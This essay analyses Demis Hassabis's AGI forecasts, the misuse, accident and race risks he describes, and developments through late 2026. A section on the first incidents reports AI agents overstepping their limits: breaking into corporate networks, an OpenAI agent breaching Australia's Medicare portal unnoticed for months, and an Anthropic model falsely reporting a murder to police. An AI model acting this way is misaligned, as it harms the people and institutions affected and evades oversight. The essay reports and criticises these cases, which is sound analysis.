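Each laboratory does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip and get 10, when they could have had 50 by testing. Both already had good tests and a reason not to use them, but an investigator who looked only at the accident would classify it as technical risk and recommend better tests.

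Someone can still be to blame for a race. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, distinguished accidents from structural problems in a comment on the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He wrote that people call what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX an accident and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. By that standard the AI race is only partly structural, because a few large companies, including Google, choose how fast to develop AI.

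### Two problems for engineers

The best defense of Hassabis's two dangers is that he was listing problems that need distinct technical solutions, as his remark on the 2024 podcast suggests. Stopping a malicious user and controlling an unreliable system are both jobs for an AI laboratory, which may succeed at one and still fail at the other. The blackout with ten power companies, however, needs a regulator. Shah and colleagues likewise leave structural risks out of their plan because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, should make severe ones unlikely.

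This is a reasonable way to divide up research, though the two sets of solutions are less separate than Hassabis implied. Monitoring and limits on access appear in both halves of the DeepMind plan. The solutions can also conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals people give it) plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is safer when used by well-meaning people, but it also helps malicious users do more harm. They accept that alignment need not have this effect in principle. For instance, a developer could align a model with rules that include refusing harmful requests, but the protection would depend on how good the rules are and how well they resist tampering.

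The defense is weaker when people treat the pair as a full account of what could go wrong. Hassabis encouraged this when he told Perrigo that if "we" get both right, an amazing future should follow. The ten power companies got both right and still had a blackout. But when Perrigo asked later in the same interview what kept him up at night, Hassabis began with international standards and cooperation between countries, companies and researchers, and only then returned to control and access.

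He had made the connection more directly in February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris where the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement. He told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe, and that without international rules nations would end up competing. In his 2026 essay, Hassabis wrote that he was confident people could solve the technical problems, but only if they gave themselves enough time, and that the commercial and geopolitical race was preventing this. The standards body he proposed there would address his two dangers by testing models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. It could also address the race by coordinating a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

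## How the forecast and the warnings have fared, June 2025 to December 2026

None of Hassabis's dates for AGI had arrived by December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether his forecast was right. But he has revised it since the second Hard Fork interview, and AI systems have made progress on the two gaps he described. He warned that agents could become a danger before AGI arrives, and they have already caused some trouble.

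### From "five to ten years" to "two to three"

At first the forecast barely moved. In December 2025 Hassabis still told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away. The next month, on a panel in Davos with Dario Amodei, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him that he had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline," according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The two answers do not quite match, because someone who thinks AGI will most likely come between December 2030 and December 2035 must put the chance of an earlier arrival below 50%.

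In May 2026, around Google's I/O conference, Hassabis told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. At Stanford, in I/O week, he put it at "20, 30 plus or minus a year," according to a machine-made transcript that McDowell (2026) published in June; "20, 30" is evidently an error for 2030. 澎湃新闻 reported the estimate as three to five years, give or take a year. Three to five years is a fair conversion of 2029 to 2031, but the additional year counts his margin twice.

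In October he told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as Kanchwala reports.

| Date and place | What he said | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Hard Fork | Mostly five to ten years away | May 2030 to May 2035 |
| December 2025, Axios event | Five to ten years | December 2030 to December 2035 |
| January 2026, Davos | Same timeline, recalled as 50% by the end of the decade | An even chance by about 2030 |
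| May 2026, Axios interview | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to about 2030 |
| May 2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026, The Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Hassabis's estimates probably followed a less orderly sequence. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he told Big Technology AGI was five to ten years away "at the earliest," and Kanchwala notes that other outlets quoted longer estimates from Davos and a summit in India in February 2026.

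Between May 2025 and October 2026, the early end of his range moved about a year and a half closer and the late end more than five and a half years, so most of the change came from dropping the later dates. In 2025 he allowed that the missing breakthroughs might take until the mid-2030s. He told Axios in May 2026 that he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, which would be a reason to stop allowing for this. But four months earlier, in Davos, he had said that one or two ingredients might still be missing. In April, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), he listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems.

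A one-year range is also a strong claim for someone who thinks breakthroughs are unpredictable. Hassabis complained at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements about AI. The reports of his October estimate give no probability, so it may be only his best guess. It also lies entirely within the range of January 2028 to January 2030 that he gave Kantrowitz 21 months earlier, in January 2025, so it added very little to what he had already said.

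Hassabis had some reasons to name an early date that were unrelated to the evidence. He admitted to Axios that his remark at I/O that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity" was "a little bit provocative," and that he wanted to make governments and economists prepare faster. By October he had also given up running Google DeepMind, so he no longer had a manager's reason to set deadlines late. But the new job cannot explain the whole revision, which began in May, when he was still chief executive.

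澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-design company that Hassabis also runs, as one basis for the new estimate. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. Such progress is weak evidence for the estimate, because success in drug design would show that specialized AI can speed up medicine but little about when one system will be able to do everything a brain can.

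### A headline about the galaxy

On 10 June 2025, less than three weeks after the Hard Fork interview, Futurism published a much stranger version of the forecast, reporting that Hassabis expected AI to let people colonize the galaxy starting in five years (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"...*). The article drew on an interview with WIRED, in which Hassabis described an era of "maximum human flourishing" when people travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy, and added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."

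The quotation is real, but the headline omits a condition. As Wilkins explains in the article, Hassabis was describing what should follow if AGI arrives, and he gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving in the next five to ten years. It is also unclear what "that" refers to. He may have meant that the era would begin in 2030 and that space travel would come later in it. His remarks at Stanford a year later support this reading. He spoke of traveling to the stars and using the resources of the solar system over the next "10, 20, 30 years," and only if people get the technology right.

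Wilkins then questions the claim by supposing that the industry invents AGI within the next year, several years earlier than Hassabis had forecast. But Hassabis is partly to blame for the headline, because "will begin to happen in 2030" is much more definite than an even chance of AGI sometime in the following decade.

### Posing problems as well as solving them

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 met the easier half of the standard for invention that Hassabis had set on Hard Fork. He had explained in Davos that this half was likely to come first because a computer can check a proof, while a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics may need an experiment, which takes time. He still considered the other half "much much harder" and called it the highest level of scientific creativity.

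Computers have been making conjectures for decades. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures about networks of points and links, and mathematicians proved some and refuted others. *Generating conjectures on fundamental constants with the Ramanujan Machine* (Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches for new formulas for numbers such as pi. It keeps formulas that match the number to many decimal places, which people can then try to prove.

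DeepMind's own example, a paper Hassabis co-authored, is closer to what he has in mind. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a model to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometry. Its predictions were surprisingly accurate, so they examined which geometric measurements it relied on. The mathematicians on the team decided the pattern was interesting and used those measurements to formulate a conjecture. Their first version was false, but they proved a corrected one.

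None of these conjectures has been nearly as influential as the Riemann hypothesis. They do show that the difficulty is in picking out the few conjectures that matter, since producing them is easy. On the available evidence, this part of the gap remains.

Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test," in which a system would learn only what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and then have to make the discovery itself. In Kanchwala's account, the knowledge stops in 1911 and the system has to find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the knowledge stops in 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity. The 1911 version gives the system a considerable head start, because Einstein had by then published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

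Everyone already knows the right answer to the test and how important it was, so nobody has to wait decades to judge the result. But the test would be hard to run fairly. A single later textbook in the training data could give the answer away. Far less text survives from before 1901 or 1911 than today's models learn from, so a model might fail only because it had too little training data.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

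The other gap was consistency. Hassabis wanted a system in which experts would need months to find an obvious flaw. Even a non-expert can find one such flaw, a confident answer to a question the model cannot answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this. In November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

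These percentages leave out the questions that a model gets right, so they are easy to misread. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten. Its rate is 100%. Another model answers 20 correctly, guesses wrongly on eight and answers "I don't know" to the remaining 72. Its rate is only 10%, although it makes almost as many mistakes and gives far fewer correct answers.

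Even so, a model that guesses about half the time when it does not know something would fail Hassabis's test in minutes. Google's low figures suggest that developers can greatly reduce such guessing, but they do not show that a model has stopped making the silly reasoning errors he also complained of. According to 24matins, he still said in April 2026 that a system might solve a complex mathematical problem and then make a mistake in elementary logic.

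### Coding agents a year later

In the May 2025 interview with The New York Times, Hassabis said that coding agents "can't do things on their own." That remark went out of date quickly. Eight months later, in Davos, Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code themselves but edited what the model wrote. By late 2026, agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

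Hassabis was describing the agents of 2025, so the remark was not a failed prediction. But he does seem to have been surprised by how fast they improved. He said at Stanford that agents had become genuinely useful that year, and that several things he had thought were further off were coming together. This is probably the best explanation he has given for moving his forecast. He told Axios that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, but called this only "soft self-improvement" because the systems were not yet getting better on their own.

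### The first incidents

More autonomous agents can do more damage. Hassabis had expected things to get "very serious" between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but trouble started earlier. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Most were from May or June, about a year after the second Hard Fork interview.

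The count is limited evidence because it includes only the incidents OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, and nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many agents were running. But other companies had incidents too. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), which draws on Reuters, mentions agents breaking into corporate networks, including that of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In another case, an Anthropic model falsely reported a murder to the police.

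In the clearest example of technical risk, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." The three-month delay should worry people more than the small damage, because a government cannot respond to a breach it does not know about. The Hard Fork question about Google's unannounced use of AlphaEvolve raised a similar worry.

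Misuse also continued, apparently with equally modest results. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

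Hassabis counts states among the bad actors, but these campaigns are very different from the toxins he described to Perrigo. Both combined ChatGPT with traditional methods, so it is hard to know how much the AI added. They do illustrate his argument about open models, since OpenAI would have had no accounts to ban if the operators had downloaded an open model instead.

Hassabis does not think the incidents of 2026 were the serious trouble he had predicted. According to The News International, he said in Dublin on 14 October that current systems were not yet powerful enough to do major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not improve. The end of that period, October 2028, is not much later than the window he gave in 2025, while his date for AGI has come much closer. The gap between serious trouble and AGI has therefore shrunk from about two years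 or more to perhaps a year, or to nothing.

He had hoped to use that time to learn. He told Axios in May that the coming year of agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He also called Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, "a good warning shot across the bow," because it had caught businesses and governments unprepared.

At Stanford he was also more explicit about the race between laboratories. He called it a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of trap in which two laboratories both skip their tests. He said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, perhaps ten years later. Society would not have had to wait for the benefits, because the researchers could have split off specialized systems like AlphaFold along the way. If he is right, a delay would hold back far fewer cures than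 people usually assume. It would still hold back some benefits, since he also expects general systems to advance science.

### A new job and a standards body

Hassabis now has more time to work on this problem and less direct control over what Google builds. He handed over daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which Pichai and Hassabis published on Google's site in August 2026, confirmed the change and said that Hassabis would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs. Two accounts of the change may both be true. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted to concentrate on the big picture. Nolan describes a restructuring that followed delayed models and a series of prominent departures.

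Hassabis does not appear to have returned to *Hard Fork* in 2026. When the hosts visited I/O that May, their guest was Pichai, according to The New York Times' episode description.

In July, shortly before he changed jobs, Hassabis published his essay proposing a US-led standards body. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him calling the time remaining a "precious window before AGI arrives." Yet in October he told The Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation." In 程's fuller account, Hassabis said that regulating something people do not yet fully understand would be completely wrong, because the rules would almost inevitably be bad.

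The two positions are compatible if he objects to fixed rules rather than to oversight itself, as his other remarks suggest. He said at Stanford that anything regulators had written two years earlier would almost certainly be wrong by now, and asked for "smart regulation" that could change quickly. In Dublin, a week before the Wall Street Journal interview appeared, he supported an international standards body whose certification process would be proportionate to the risks and adapt as the technology changed. InternetUA reports that he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar restrictions.

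A flexible body would still have to decide which tests a model must pass, and Hassabis said at Stanford that leading scientists would "definitely" not agree on even a short list of checks. He wanted the leading laboratories to inform the rules, since they see the technology first, but the rules would restrain those same laboratories. If the tests were voluntary, a laboratory that skipped them would gain an advantage. Making them compulsory would require passing a law before anyone fully understands the technology.

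In his October remark, Hassabis also assumes that a bad rule does more harm than no rule. That is plausible for a detailed technical standard that soon becomes obsolete or discourages useful research. It is much less plausible for a duty to tell a government within days that an agent has broken into its health records, since reporting a break-in requires no understanding of how the agent works. Hassabis says that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, so if governments wait to understand it before regulating it, AGI may arrive first on his own forecast.
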